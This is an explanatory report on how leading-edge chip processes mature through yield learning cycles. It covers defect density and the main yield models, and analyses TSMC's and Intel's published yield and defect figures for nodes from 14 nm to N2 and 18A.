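# How many yield learning cycles it takes to mature a leading-edge chip process

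## What is a yield learning cycle, and when is a process mature?

Semiconductor companies develop their manufacturing processes in generations, called nodes. TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States make the most advanced logic chips, and each introduces a new node, with a name such as N5 or 18A, every two or three years. Most of the chips on a new node's first wafers fail, and engineers spend years finding out why and adjusting the process until most chips work. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work and meet their specification, and the industry calls the effort to raise it yield learning.

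In a yield learning cycle, engineers run wafers through the whole process, test them, work out what went wrong, make a change and run more wafers. Each cycle takes months, so the time a node needs to mature depends heavily on how many cycles must run in sequence. AI could in principle shorten that time by helping engineers learn more from each cycle or by making cycles faster. How much it could do either depends on what happens within a cycle and on when a process counts as mature.

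### From wafer to chip

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon, 300 mm across in a modern factory (a "fab"). It has room for roughly 600 chips of 1 cm², or about 60 of 8 cm². *How microchips are made*, by ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced lithography machines, describes a chip as a stack of up to 100 patterned layers that must line up with one another to within nanometres.

The fab builds these layers by repeating much the same steps. One machine deposits a film of metal or insulator, and another coats it with photoresist, a light-sensitive material. A lithography scanner then shines ultraviolet light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for that layer, and steps across the wafer printing one copy after another. Etching removes the film wherever the resist leaves it bare. The fab then strips the remaining resist and cleans, polishes, sometimes heats, and measures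 the wafer. EmbeddedRelated, a site for electronics engineers, lists these steps but notes that their order changes from layer to layer, and that some layers need foreign atoms implanted into the silicon instead of a film on top.

Engineers usually count masks, since each mask represents one pass through the routine. A 2017 article in Semiconductor Engineering reported 40 to 50 masks for a 28 nm process and 60 for 14 or 10 nm, and projected 80 to 85 at 7 nm and perhaps 100 at 5 nm if the industry kept its existing light sources. The industry instead adopted extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a much shorter wavelength and can print in one exposure a pattern that had needed several masks. McLellan (2020), in *Details of TSMC's IEDM Presentation on N5*, estimated about 75 masks for N5 from a TSMC graph that had no absolute scale, and Scotten Jones, an independent cost analyst, estimated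 about 70. That would make N5 the first TSMC node with fewer masks than the one before.

The number of individual steps is larger and vaguer. Semiconductor Engineering put it at 600 to 1,000 or more, and the US Semiconductor Industry Association put it at up to 1,400 in a 2021 statement quoted by EmbeddedRelated. Newer transistors have not reduced the number. According to *The Angstrom Era Explained* (2026), from the equipment maker Applied Materials, the latest type of transistor, called gate-all-around, takes more than 500 steps by itself, and the most advanced AI chips then need over 20 layers of metal wiring on top. Fabs call the transistor steps the front end of line and the wiring steps the back end.

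A new node yields poorly because small losses compound over many steps. If each of 1,000 steps independently spoils one chip in a thousand, only 37% of the chips survive. For 90% to survive, the average step can spoil no more than about one in ten thousand.

### One full-flow cycle

In a learning cycle, engineers simulate, run a group of wafers with some variations among them, measure and analyse the results, then improve the process and run it again. Shang-Yi Chiang, who took over research and development at TSMC in 1997, describes the cycle this way in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022).

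A cycle begins when a simulation or test results from earlier wafers suggest that a setting is wrong, such as an etch that runs too long or a film that is too thin. To check this, engineers set up a split lot. A lot is a group of wafers, usually 25, that travel through the fab together. At the suspect step, some wafers in the lot get the old setting and others get one or more new ones. All the other steps are the same, so any difference in the results most likely comes from the changed setting.

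Trying several settings is worthwhile even when the first one works, because production machines deviate from their settings all the time. Chiang remembers a transistor designer at TSMC who would pick a combination of settings that met every requirement and never check nearby settings, even though a slight deviation could make the transistor much worse. A fab needs a process window, a range of settings within which the chips still work, and a split lot can show how wide that window is.

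The lot then goes through the remaining steps, which take a day or more per mask layer and are by far the slowest part of the cycle. During these steps, inspection machines scan a sample of the wafers and record where new defects have appeared. The fab also builds small test structures in the narrow strips between the chips. Engineers test these electrically once partway through, typically after the first metal layer, and more thoroughly at the end, to see whether the transistors and wires have the right properties. Finally, every chip gets an electrical test through fine probes that touch its contact pads. The results form a wafer map, a record of which positions passed and which failed.

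Engineers start with the wafer map when they look for the causes of yield loss. *Yield Modeling and Analysis* (Leachman, 2014) describes how they do this, drawing on a survey of five chip companies that Robert Leachman, a professor of industrial engineering at Berkeley, conducted with a colleague in 2002 and 2003. Engineers lay the wafer map over the inspection maps to see which kinds of visible defect make chips fail. They also look for patterns, since a ring of dead chips, a bad edge and a chequerboard each suggest a different cause. They search the records for a machine or recipe that all the bad wafers have in common. If a chip contains memory, they use the addresses of the failing cells to locate the fault. If these checks point to a likely source, a failure analysis laboratory examines individual chips to find the physical cause. The engineers then add up the losses they can explain,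 compare the sum with the total loss, and complete the cycle by deciding what to change, such as a recipe, a mask or the way they clean a machine.

A fab starts new lots while earlier ones are still being processed, and many experiments on different parts of the process run side by side. A cycle has to wait for another only when it needs that cycle's result. This happens often, because large yield losses hide small ones. In the fabs that Leachman surveyed, transistor problems dominated during development and early production, and wiring problems dominated later. The wiring problems had been there from the start, but engineers could not see them until they had dealt with the transistor problems.

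A short loop avoids part of this difficulty by taking wafers through only some of the steps, such as the wiring layers without any transistors underneath, which gives an answer in a fraction of the time. Semiconductor Engineering's *Next Steps For Improving Yield* describes a method similar to a short loop, in which engineers take product wafers at the first metal layer, add extra masks that route connections out to test pads, and measure the characteristics of all the transistors in parallel, without waiting for the rest of the wiring. However, a short loop misses the effects of the skipped steps. Later heating can alter a transistor that measured well at the first metal layer, and a stack of films can put stress on the layers below it. Because a short loop doesn't produce a finished chip, engineers can only infer the effect on yield, and the change eventually has to go through a full-flow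 cycle.

### What makes a chip fail

Fabs occasionally lose an entire wafer to breakage or a skipped step. The industry tracks these losses separately, as line yield. The losses that matter for yield learning are individual chips that fail on wafers that reach the final test, and they come in three kinds.

Particles cause most random defects. A speck of dust too small to see can short two wires or leave a gap in one. According to ASML, fabs filter their air until a cubic metre holds no more than ten particles between 100 and 200 nm across, but the process machines also shed particles. A particle can land anywhere, so it ruins whichever chip it lands on. Fabs reduce these defects slowly, by making their equipment and processing cleaner.

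Systematic defects result from the way a layout and a process interact. The process prints some shape in the design badly, and that shape fails repeatedly in the same place. Semiconductor Engineering's *Systematic Yield Issues Now Top Priority At Advanced Nodes* describes a typical case. Engineers found a short between neighbouring contacts and traced it to the layout, so cleaning would not have helped. They fixed it with optical proximity correction, which alters the shapes on the mask to allow for the way light distorts them. This widened the spacing and raised yield at the edge of the wafer.

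Leachman uses "systematic" more broadly, for any loss that leaves a pattern in space or time, including losses from a bad week on a dirty machine or from poor film control at the wafer's edge, the most common systematic problem in his survey. By that definition, systematic losses exceeded random ones in eight of the eleven products for which he published a breakdown. Those products date from the 350 to 130 nm nodes, so the proportion may be quite different now. His explanation of why some fabs underrated such losses is probably less dated. Their methods were good at finding particles, and one company told him, "We work on the problems that we can see." Similarly, *A Yield Model Incorporating Random and Systematic Yield Part I* (Melzner, 2008) noted that engineers had modelled random losses successfully since the 1980s but had nothing comparable for systematic ones.

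Parametric losses are chips that function but miss their specification, usually because of variation in the transistors. Each transistor switches on at a certain threshold voltage, and lowering that threshold makes it faster but leakier. Small variations in film thickness and line width across the wafer shift the thresholds, so some chips are too slow to sell at the intended speed and others draw too much current. Inspection may not reveal either problem. To bring the average threshold back to its target and narrow the spread, engineers need electrical measurements from many chips.

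### From defect density to yield

The standard measure of how clean a process is, defect density or D0, is the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre. A chip of area A then has, on average, A × D0 of them. If defects fall independently of one another, the number on any given chip follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of finding exactly k defects is (A × D0)^k × exp(−A × D0) / k!. A chip works only if k is zero, which leaves the Poisson yield model:

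Y = exp(−A × D0)

A process can be good enough for phone processors while still impractical for large AI processors, because larger chips have lower yields at the same D0. At a D0 of 0.5, a chip of 1 cm², about the size of a phone processor, yields 61%. A chip of 8 cm², close to the largest that a scanner can print in one exposure, yields 2%, or about one good chip per wafer. At a D0 of 0.1, the small chip yields 90% and the large one 45%.

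The model also lets engineers calculate how much a given repair will raise yield, because D0 is the sum of the defect densities contributed by each layer. A repair that removes 0.05 defects per cm² from one layer multiplies the yield of the 1 cm² chip by exp(0.05), a gain of 5%. The same repair multiplies the yield of the 8 cm² chip by exp(0.4), a gain of 49%.

Real defects cluster around a scratch or a shower of particles from one machine, rather than falling independently as the Poisson model assumes. Clustering raises yield because ten defects that land on one chip kill only that chip instead of ten. The Poisson model therefore underestimates yield, slightly for small chips and badly for large ones. Leachman considers it accurate for chips up to about 0.25 cm², or wherever A × D0 is below 1.

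B. T. Murphy of Bell Labs dealt with this by letting the defect density itself vary from place to place, and averaging the Poisson yield over that variation. If the density follows a triangular distribution between zero and 2 × D0, with its peak at D0, the result is the Murphy model:

Y = [(1 − exp(−A × D0)) / (A × D0)]²

A gamma distribution in place of the triangle gives the negative binomial model, which has an extra number, the cluster parameter α:

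Y = (1 + A × D0 / α)^(−α)

A small α means heavy clustering. When α is above about 10, the model is nearly identical to the Poisson model, and at 5 it is close to Murphy's. Engineers can estimate α from counts of defects per chip, but an outsider who knows only a yield and a chip size cannot. The table gives the yields for the same two chips under each model, with two values of α chosen only for illustration.

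| Model | 1 cm², D0 = 0.5 | 1 cm², D0 = 0.1 | 8 cm², D0 = 0.5 | 8 cm², D0 = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 61% | 90% | 2% | 45% |
| Murphy | 62% | 91% | 6% | 47% |
| Negative binomial, α = 2 | 64% | 91% | 11% | 51% |
| Negative binomial, α = 1 | 67% | 91% | 20% | 56% |

The choice of model hardly affects the predicted yield of the small chip, but it changes the prediction for the large chip on an immature process tenfold. The choice also matters when someone calculates defect density from a reported yield. If a company reports that an 8 cm² chip yields 20%, the Poisson model gives a D0 of 0.20, Murphy's model gives 0.24, and the negative binomial model with α = 1 gives 0.50. A D0 quoted for a large chip is therefore hard to interpret unless the model is named.

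None of these formulas includes systematic losses. The usual fix is to add a factor, Y = Ys × exp(−A × D0), where Ys is the yield the process would have with no random defects. In one example, Leachman used a stack of 755 wafer maps to separate the two kinds of loss. The average yield was 43.1%, while the best single position away from the edge reached 57%. Some of that 57% was luck, since it was the best of 372 positions. After correcting for this, he estimated that random defects alone would have allowed a yield of 51.8%, which put Ys at 83%. An outsider without the wafer maps would have attributed the whole loss to D0. Many published values of D0 probably include some systematic loss in this way, so they are best read as a summary of how well a process yields for a given chip area.

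### The stages of a node, and where to start and stop counting

Development begins with path-finding, in which a small team chooses the transistor structure and materials, largely through simulation and short loops. The team then combines the pieces into a complete process. The first wafers to complete it with working test circuits are called first silicon. These circuits are typically memory blocks, which are dense and easy to diagnose, plus some logic.

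From then on, engineers can learn from full-flow cycles. The company finalizes the design rules relatively early. These rules specify what shapes chip designers may draw. In Leachman's survey, they were very hard to change afterwards, so engineers mostly had to solve later problems by changing the process. Customers try out the node on shuttles, which are wafers that carry prototypes of many different designs.

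Next comes risk production. In Tom's Hardware's *Intel announces 18A process node has entered risk production* (2025), Intel's Kevin O'Buckley describes it as the point at which the company freezes the technology and starts to scale up from hundreds of units a day to hundreds of thousands. Despite the freeze, Intel still adjusts its manufacturing flow throughout this stage, according to the same article, and customers accept weaker yield guarantees in return for early chips. Risk production usually begins 12 to 24 months before mass production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's performance-enhanced 18A-P process enters risk production* (2026). TSMC planned a similar or slightly shorter gap for N5. McLellan dates its risk production to March 2019 and reported that volume production was due in the first half of 2020.

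Volume production, the sustained manufacture of chips for sale in large numbers, has a starting date but builds up gradually. TSMC's N2 entered mass production in the fourth quarter of 2025, and TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reported that five fabs were due to ramp up N2 production during 2026.

It makes sense to start counting cycles at first silicon, because before then there is no complete wafer to learn from and path-finding has no clear beginning. This also fits industry usage. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors' *Yield Enhancement* (2003) describes the work as raising yield from the level reached in research and development to mature yield, and assumes a baseline process that already functions.

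The endpoint is less obvious, and the choice makes a large difference to the measured time. Leachman timed the front-runners among the five companies he studied from the first start of a product-like wafer. At the 350 nm node, they needed 16 months to cut yield loss to 50% on a standard 0.5 cm² chip, and 55 months, more than three times as long, to cut it to 20%. At 180 nm, the same milestones took 24 and 36 months.

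Two end points are useful. One is the start of volume production, which is easy to identify because companies announce it. But its timing is partly a commercial decision, since a company whose first product is a small phone chip can start at a defect density too high for a maker of large processors. The other is a D0 of about 0.1, which depends more on the process itself and less on its customers. This is just a round number at which small chips yield about 90% and the largest ones about half. By then, most of the yield learning is done, at least for small chips.

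Other people's counts also depend on where they start and stop. Chiang told the Computer History Museum that a generation took "about six" learning cycles in his early years at TSMC, not counting the short loops. His count starts at simulation, before first silicon, and stops when the generation is "complete", which presumably means it has been released from development, though its yield may not yet be mature.

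Neither end point covers reliability qualification, a separate test of whether working chips keep working. At the 0.18-micron node, a new insulating material passed all of TSMC's reliability criteria in development but then failed in volume production.

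## What do TSMC's published defect curves show?

At its annual technology symposium, TSMC shows customers how defect density (D0) is falling on each new node. It usually plots D0 as a curve alongside those of earlier nodes at the same stage of development, and leaves out most of the numbers. Outsiders also have one absolute value for each of N7 and N5. These values suggest that both nodes reached a D0 of about 0.1 within three quarters of the start of volume production.

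### The April 2025 chart

TSMC's chart covering the most nodes dates from April 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*, it plots defect density (D0) from three quarters before mass production (TSMC's usual term for volume production) to six quarters after. It has one curve each for N7, N5, N3 and N2, and the first three include the later variants N6, N4 and N3P, respectively. Defect density falls on all four curves as production grows. N5 improved fastest early on, and N7 most gradually.

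N2 was still two quarters away from mass production, so its curve could only run from three quarters before mass production to two. Any claim about its slope rests on about two quarterly values. Press accounts also disagree on where the curve lay. Tom's Hardware first says N2's defect density was below that of all three predecessors at the same stage, but later in the same article says it started above N5 and closely followed N3. TweakTown's *TSMC's new 2nm node progressing smoothly* puts N2 level with N5 and better than N3 and N7. The chart in Tom's Hardware can't settle the matter because the site redrew it with an image generator, which may have misplaced the lines.

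In all the accounts, N2 was doing at least about as well as N3 had. This is a good result because N2 is TSMC's first node with gate-all-around transistors. The three nodes before it used FinFETs, an older design in which the gate covers three sides of a thin silicon fin. A new transistor design can fail in new ways, and the change could easily have set TSMC back by several quarters.

On the same slide, TSMC named production volume and product diversity as the main drivers of defect reduction. Rare faults show up sooner with more wafers, and each new product's layout can expose systematic defects that earlier ones didn't trigger. The curves therefore partly reflect how much TSMC was producing, and a node with more customers should improve more per quarter even if each learning cycle takes just as long.

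### Absolute values for N7 and N5

In the AnandTech article *'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'*, Cutress (2020) gives N7 a D0 of 0.09 per cm² three quarters after volume production began. That is slightly below the 0.1 that marks a mature process. Cutress considers anything below 0.5 good.

One estimate put N5 at 0.10 to 0.11 defects per square centimeter in August 2020, one or two quarters into volume production, and TSMC expected to get below 0.10 the next quarter. This fits TSMC's claim that N5 had fewer defects than N7 at the same stage. Part of the reason may be that N5 made greater use of EUV lithography, which reduces the number of process steps and so the opportunities for defects.

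The N5 value is less reliable than the N7 value because TSMC announced the N7 value, whereas Cutress read the N5 value off a graph. He doesn't say whether the graph's vertical axis had numbers or whether he worked out the scale from N7's known 0.09. If he used N7 to set the scale, any error in its value would carry over to N5.

TSMC showed the N5 data on both a logarithmic and a linear axis. On a linear axis, a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 looks smaller than a fall from 1.0 to 0.5, although both are halvings and may take equally long. A curve that flattens towards the right on a linear axis therefore doesn't by itself mean that TSMC had stopped learning.

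### The N5 test chip

Eight months earlier, in December 2019, TSMC reported at the International Electron Devices Meeting that an N5 test chip yielded about 80% on average and more than 90% on the best wafer. Cutress (2019), in *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020*, converted this into a much higher D0 of 1.27 per cm².

To do so, he had to work out the chip's area. It contained 256 megabits of SRAM, the fast memory built into logic chips, and TSMC gave the area of its smallest memory cell as 0.021 square micrometres, so the memory cells covered 5.376 mm². Memory took up 30% of the chip, logic 60% and input and output circuits the rest, so the whole chip should measure 5.376 / 0.3 = 17.92 mm². An online calculator estimated that 3,252 such chips would fit on a wafer, and a D0 of 1.271 reproduced the 80% yield. (The calculator evidently uses Murphy's model, since the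 Poisson model gives 1.25.) At that D0, a phone processor of 1 cm² would yield 32%.

TSMC's paper described two chips, one of which contained only SRAM, and Cutress found it unclear which had yielded 80%. If it was the SRAM-only chip, D0 would be 4.26 and the phone processor would yield 5.4%. That yield is hard to believe, because David Schor of the chip site WikiChip told Cutress that even 32% was a little low for risk production.

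The area of the larger chip is also uncertain. Cutress counted only the memory cells, but a memory block needs other circuits to select, read and write them, so the chip was probably larger than he estimated and its D0 lower. He also attributed all the yield loss to random defects. The table uses Murphy's model to give D0 under different assumptions. The two-thirds and 10% figures are only illustrations.

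| Assumption about the chip that yielded 80% | Area | D0 per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM only | 5.4 mm² | 4.26 |
| Mixed chip, memory cells fill the whole memory area | 17.9 mm² | 1.27 |
| Mixed chip, cells fill two-thirds of the memory area | 26.9 mm² | 0.85 |
| Mixed chip of the original size, 10% of chips lost to other causes | 17.9 mm² | 0.66 |
| Mixed chip, both corrections | 26.9 mm² | 0.44 |

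Losses from other causes matter so much here because the chip is small. At a D0 of 0.1, random defects would ruin only 2% of chips this size, so a modest loss at the wafer's edge, for instance, would outweigh them. The published yields suggest that the wafers did have losses from other causes. Each wafer held over 3,000 chips, so if defects were independent, chance would move a wafer's yield by only about one percentage point. The best wafer was ten points above average, so something must have differed between wafers. Some may have been made with experimental settings.

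The memory is another reason not to compare this chip with later figures. SRAM packs transistors and wires more tightly than logic does, so it is vulnerable to smaller particles. The test chip also had no self-repair circuitry. Commercial chips usually have spare rows or columns of memory that can replace faulty ones, which saves many chips that would otherwise fail. If the D0 in TSMC's curves comes from products with repairable memory, some of the apparent improvement since the test chip is due to repair. The published accounts of the curves don't explain how TSMC calculates D0.

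A difference in pass criteria has the opposite effect. Cutress points out that a test chip may pass if it merely turns on, while a product must also meet its speed and power specifications.

At face value, N5's D0 fell from 1.27 to about 0.105 between December 2019 and August 2020, a twelvefold improvement. That would require D0 to halve about every ten weeks, roughly the time a single lot takes to get through 75 mask layers at one day per layer. Together, the two corrections in the table reduce the improvement to fourfold, which seems more plausible. The test wafers were probably also several months old by the time of the conference, so TSMC would have had longer to achieve the improvement. The test chip is good evidence that N5's defect density during risk production was still several times its later level, but weaker evidence of the exact multiple.

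### N3 and N2

TSMC has compared N3, which went into volume production in late 2022, with other nodes but has not published absolute D0 values for it as it did for N7 and N5. The 2025 chart also combines N3 and N3P in a single curve, which could hide the yield problems that the German site ComputerBase has reported for N3P.

N2 has had more publicity, but TSMC has published hardly any more numbers for it. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC says N2 development moved from "baseline consolidation" to "yield enhancement" that year. Volume production began in the fourth quarter, so TSMC started selling N2 wafers while its engineers were still working to raise the yield. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told analysts that N2 had entered production "with good yield" but gave no figure, in both the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) and the *Q1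 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

At its April 2026 symposium, TSMC claimed a better yield learning curve for N2 than for N3. TechNode, Nenni's *Dr. Cliff Hou and the TSMC N2 Process Technology* (2026), and Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* all repeat the claim, but they are reporting the same company presentations, so they don't independently confirm it.

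The N2 ramp is also larger than earlier ones. TSMC builds its large fabs in phases, each practically a factory of its own. According to Tom's Hardware, in spring 2026 it was ramping up N2 in two phases at Hsinchu, near its main research centre, and one at Kaohsiung in southern Taiwan, with two more planned at Kaohsiung by the end of the year. TSMC expects to produce 45% more wafers in N2's first year than in N3's. Customers have also adopted N2 faster. Wang (2026), in *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm*, reported four times as many tape-outs (finished designs that customers hand over for manufacture) as for N3 at the same stage.

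TSMC regards volume and product diversity as the drivers of defect reduction, and these alone should make N2 improve faster than N3. Tom's Hardware suggests that ramping several phases at once may speed up learning further. Each phase produces its own data on machines and defects, and a fix that works in one can be applied to all of them. To make this possible, TSMC uses a central control system meant to keep recipes and machine settings the same everywhere, and a programme that brings research and factory staff together. TSMC credits the programme with transferring N2 between fabs 20% faster than N3, but it hasn't disclosed how long a transfer takes. Tom's Hardware admits that it is partly guessing how the system and the programme work.

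Five phases can run more wafers and experiments in parallel, but each wafer still takes as long as before to get through the fab. If N2's curve really is better than N3's, TSMC may have learned more per quarter without shortening any cycle. More phases also mean more machines to keep matched, so some of the extra effort goes into problems a single phase wouldn't have.

N2 volume took time to build. In the first quarter of 2026, N3, N5 and N7 made up the full 74% of wafer revenue that TSMC attributed to advanced nodes, which left almost nothing for N2. Its share was 3% in the second quarter, according to *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Comptoir Hardware's *TSMC muscle encore sa production de puces en 2 nm* (2026) put output at about 20,000 wafers a month at the end of July and cited a Taiwanese press report that TSMC was aiming for 120,000 a month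 by the end of the year.

Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) reported that N2 shipments had grown enough by the third quarter to lower TSMC's gross margin. This doesn't necessarily indicate poor yield, because a new node also brings heavy depreciation on new equipment, and TSMC had already predicted in January that N2 would reduce its margin in the second half of the year.

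### What the curves leave out

Zero on the time axis marks the start of mass production, a date that TSMC chooses. For N2, it came two quarters before the node reached 3% of wafer revenue. If D0 is halving every two quarters, declaring mass production one quarter later lowers the plotted D0 at every labelled stage by 29%. That could change the ranking of two nodes whose curves are close together, as those of N2 and N5 apparently are.

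The 2025 chart also starts late, probably after first silicon and most of the large early gains in yield. It covers nine quarters, while Wei told analysts in July 2026 that it now takes five to seven years to develop a node such as A14, the successor to N2, build the capacity and ramp up production, although some of that time goes into path-finding and construction.

A14 is a rare case with yield data from this earlier period. Wei reported in July that a "product-like" test vehicle had reached a yield of close to 90% on 256 megabits of SRAM, although risk production won't start until 2027. N5's test chip, with the same amount of SRAM, averaged 80% nine months after N5 entered risk production. TSMC may now raise yield further before risk production than it used to. But Wei didn't specify whether the A14 figure includes repaired memory, or whether it covers a whole chip or just the SRAM, so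 the two figures may not be comparable.

The curves also don't show the yield of individual products. A customer whose layout triggers a systematic defect, or whose chip needs unusually fast transistors, can have poor yield even on a node with a low average D0. Large chips are a particular concern. Nenni reports that TSMC expects to ship six times as many chips over 5 cm² in 2026 as in 2022, and that it has improved yield and defect density even for such complex designs, but he gives no yield or defect density figures for them.

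Nobody outside TSMC has published a check on these curves. Customers know the yields of their own chips but rarely disclose them. Xataka's *Apple encuentra en los 2 nm una salida a sus problemas* cites leaks that put N2's yield at around 60% in March 2025 and close to 90% more recently, but the leaks are unverified and omit the chip size. If the chip was a 1 cm² phone processor, D0 would have fallen from about 0.5 to 0.1, close to where N7 and N5 ended up. If it was a 0.2 cm² test chip, D0 would have fallen from about 2.6 to 0.5, still well above that level.

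## What do the Intel and Samsung figures show?

Intel and Samsung publish less about their yields than TSMC does. Intel's best public record is a few yield charts for 14 nm and a single absolute defect density (D0) for 18A. Samsung doesn't appear to have published any D0 series, so outsiders rely on press reports. These sources are too sparse to give a learning curve like TSMC's, but they are evidence that yield can fall for months during development and that a product can yield far less than D0 predicts.

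### Intel's 14 nm charts

In November 2013, William Holt, the head of Intel's manufacturing group, showed investors a chart comparing the progress of 14 nm with that of 22 nm, the node before it. The chart covered May 2013 to February 2014, with the 22 nm line shifted by two years so that both nodes were at the same point in development. The vertical axis had no values, only an arrow labelled "Increasing Yield". The slides of Holt (2014) reprint the chart.

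On earlier charts of this kind, the lines for successive nodes had been almost identical. This time, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Fox News, the new 14 nm node started with a much lower yield than its predecessor, and the yield then fell for several months before recovering. The industry site SemiWiki put the low point at around July 2013, the same month Intel told analysts that 14 nm was on track.

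In October, Intel postponed production by a quarter. Brian Krzanich, its chief executive, blamed defect density. He explained in The Register's *Krzanich* (2013) that engineers add fixes to the process in groups of up to six or seven, run wafers through, and expect a certain improvement. This time the improvement had fallen short, so they added more fixes. Grouping saves time because six fixes need one pass through the fab instead of six. But if a group falls short, engineers also have to work out which fixes failed.

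Holt's 2013 chart came with a forecast that 14 nm would match 22 nm's yield in the first quarter of 2014. But in August 2014, *Intel's 14nm Technology in Detail* (Smith, 2014) reported that 14 nm had trailed 22 nm throughout and that Intel now expected parity in the first quarter of 2015. By November 2014, Holt said the yield was in a "healthy range". *Intel 2014 Investor Meeting and 14nm Status* (Jones, 2014) agreed that yields looked good but said they had taken a long time to get there. A year later, the slides in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2015) still described 14 nm as only "trending to match" 22 nm. PC Games Hardware's *14 nm läuft schlechter als erwartet, Ausblick auf 10 und 7 nm* gave mid-2016 as the new date for parity.

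The forecast had therefore slipped by more than two years, and each time Intel had expected to catch up within about eight months. Intel's engineers made these mistakes even with all the data that outsiders lack, so extrapolating any yield curve is risky, including the better ones that companies publish today.

Intel also changed how it lined up the two nodes. In 2013 it used a fixed two-year offset, so any delay counted against 14 nm. Its product yield charts of 2014 and 2015 instead aligned the nodes by the date each one's first product qualified for sale. Since 14 nm qualified late, in the second quarter of 2014, the new alignment hid the delay up to that point. The 2014 product chart was also marked as not to scale, so it gives no D0 or reliable slope.

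The charts show that a process can start production long before its yield matures. Intel qualified its first 14 nm product about two years before it expected to match 22 nm yields. In the meantime it could sell chips, but it had to postpone most of its planned product range from 2014 to 2015. Matching 22 nm was a high standard, because Intel called that node its highest-yielding ever, so 14 nm may have reached a D0 of 0.1 well before it matched 22 nm.

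The next node, 10 nm, had the longest delay. According to SemiWiki's *Did Intel just delay their 14A node by a year?*, its first product arrived in 2019, five years after the first 14 nm product, though Intel had traditionally introduced a new node every two years.

Intel's 7 nm node, later renamed Intel 4, also ran into trouble. In July 2020, Bob Swan, Krzanich's successor, told analysts that a defect was keeping yield too low for economical production. Intel had already found the root cause, but Fortune (2020) reported that Swan expected products only in late 2022 or early 2023. That time presumably included designing products and building up production, so it doesn't measure how long the repair took. Still, finding the cause was not enough to put the node back on schedule.

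### Defect density and yield on 18A

18A is Intel's newest node in volume production. It was the first on which Intel sold chips with gate-all-around transistors and with backside power delivery, which moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer. *Continued Momentum for Intel 18A*, written by Intel vice president Sell in September 2024, put the node's defect density (D0) below 0.40 per cm².

This looked like a good result. Tom's Hardware's *Intel says defect density at 18A is 'healthy'* compared it with about 0.33 for TSMC's N7 and N5 three quarters before mass production, and assumed that 18A was at about the same stage. The figure looks even better for its stage because 18A was more than a year from launch when it reached 0.40. Intel didn't launch the first 18A product, a laptop processor called Panther Lake, until January 2026.

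Panther Lake consists of several pieces of silicon, called tiles, and Intel uses 18A only for the tile with the processor cores. TechPowerUp (2024) reported leaked dimensions that put this tile's area at about 114 mm², or 1.14 cm². At a D0 of 0.40, a tile of that size has 0.46 killer defects on average. The Poisson model predicts a yield of 63%, and Murphy's model 64%.

In the summer of 2025, however, Reuters cited unnamed sources who said that only about 5% of Panther Lake chips had met Intel's specifications in late 2024, and that about 10% did by that summer. Intel generally aims for at least 50% before it ramps up production, according to PC Gamer's account of the same report. Intel's chief financial officer, David Zinsner, disputed the yield figures, according to the news summary site Particle News.

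If Intel's D0 and the 10% yield are both right, only about one in six of the tiles without killer defects met the specification. If the yield was 5%, about one in thirteen did. If random defects had caused all the losses, a 10% yield would imply a D0 of 2.0 under the Poisson model and 2.6 under Murphy's, at least five times the figure Intel had announced. HotHardware's *Intel's Alleged 18A Chip Manufacturing Struggles* treated this mismatch as a reason to doubt Reuters.

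Irrational Analysis, in *Brief Intel 18A Yield Note*, argued that the figures were compatible because D0 leaves out parametric losses, such as tiles that work but are too slow to sell. Intel's later account supports this. In June 2026, TrendForce reported that Zinsner said Intel had worked first on stabilizing 18A's performance, and had turned to yield only once performance was largely stable. If transistor performance was unstable in 2024 and 2025, many working tiles would have missed their specification.

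Differences in how companies count yield probably explain some of the gap too. According to TweakTown's *Intel 'struggles' with next-gen Panther Lake CPUs*, Reuters' source cautioned that Intel could claim higher numbers. A company can apply looser or stricter pass criteria and count chips before or after packaging, which causes further losses. Intel also didn't specify which chip its D0 came from, and a simple test chip could have avoided systematic defects that affected Panther Lake.

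### What "7% per month" means

In November 2025, Intel's John Pitzer told an investor conference that 18A yields had been climbing steadily for seven or eight months, at 7% a month. TrendForce's *Intel's Two-Front Push* (2025) relayed the claim, which doesn't include a starting yield. The 7% could mean that yield rises by seven percentage points each month, say from 25% to 32%, or by 7% of its current value, from 25% to 26.75%. 3DTested read the figure as percentage points and calculated that a yield of 25% would reach 85% in about nine months.

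The 7% monthly improvement is almost certainly relative growth. If yield had risen by seven percentage points a month from May 2025, it would have reached at least 84% by May 2026, even starting from zero. With a yield that high, Intel is very unlikely to have still been working towards one that supports normal margins, which Zinsner was aiming for by the end of 2027.

The forum thread *Morgan Stanley reports Intel 18A yield at 50%*, begun by Chen, gives the same answer more directly. An anonymous participant who claimed to know Intel's numbers said the count of good Panther Lake tiles per wafer had grown by a factor of 1.07 each month, which multiplies the yield by 2.25 over twelve months. The participant also rejected another reader's guess that yield had reached 70% to 80%. Nobody can verify who this person is, but compound growth fits the public statements much better than a monthly gain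 in percentage points does.

Pitzer's claim is also evidence of large losses outside D0, even without relying on Reuters. If the tile started at a D0 of 0.40, eliminating every random defect would raise its yield from 63% to 100%, a gain of 58%. Growth of 7% a month compounds to 61% over seven months and 72% over eight. Intel can't have eliminated all its random defects by November 2025, so either other losses were large at the start and fell a good deal, or D0 rose after September 2024, for instance because Intel brought in new machines or changed the process to make the transistors faster.

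Yield can't grow by 7% a month for long, since a yield of 50% would pass 100% in eleven months. That growth also doesn't correspond to a fixed rate of defect reduction, because on an immature node the same relative gain can come from removing particles, correcting a layout or making the transistors more uniform.

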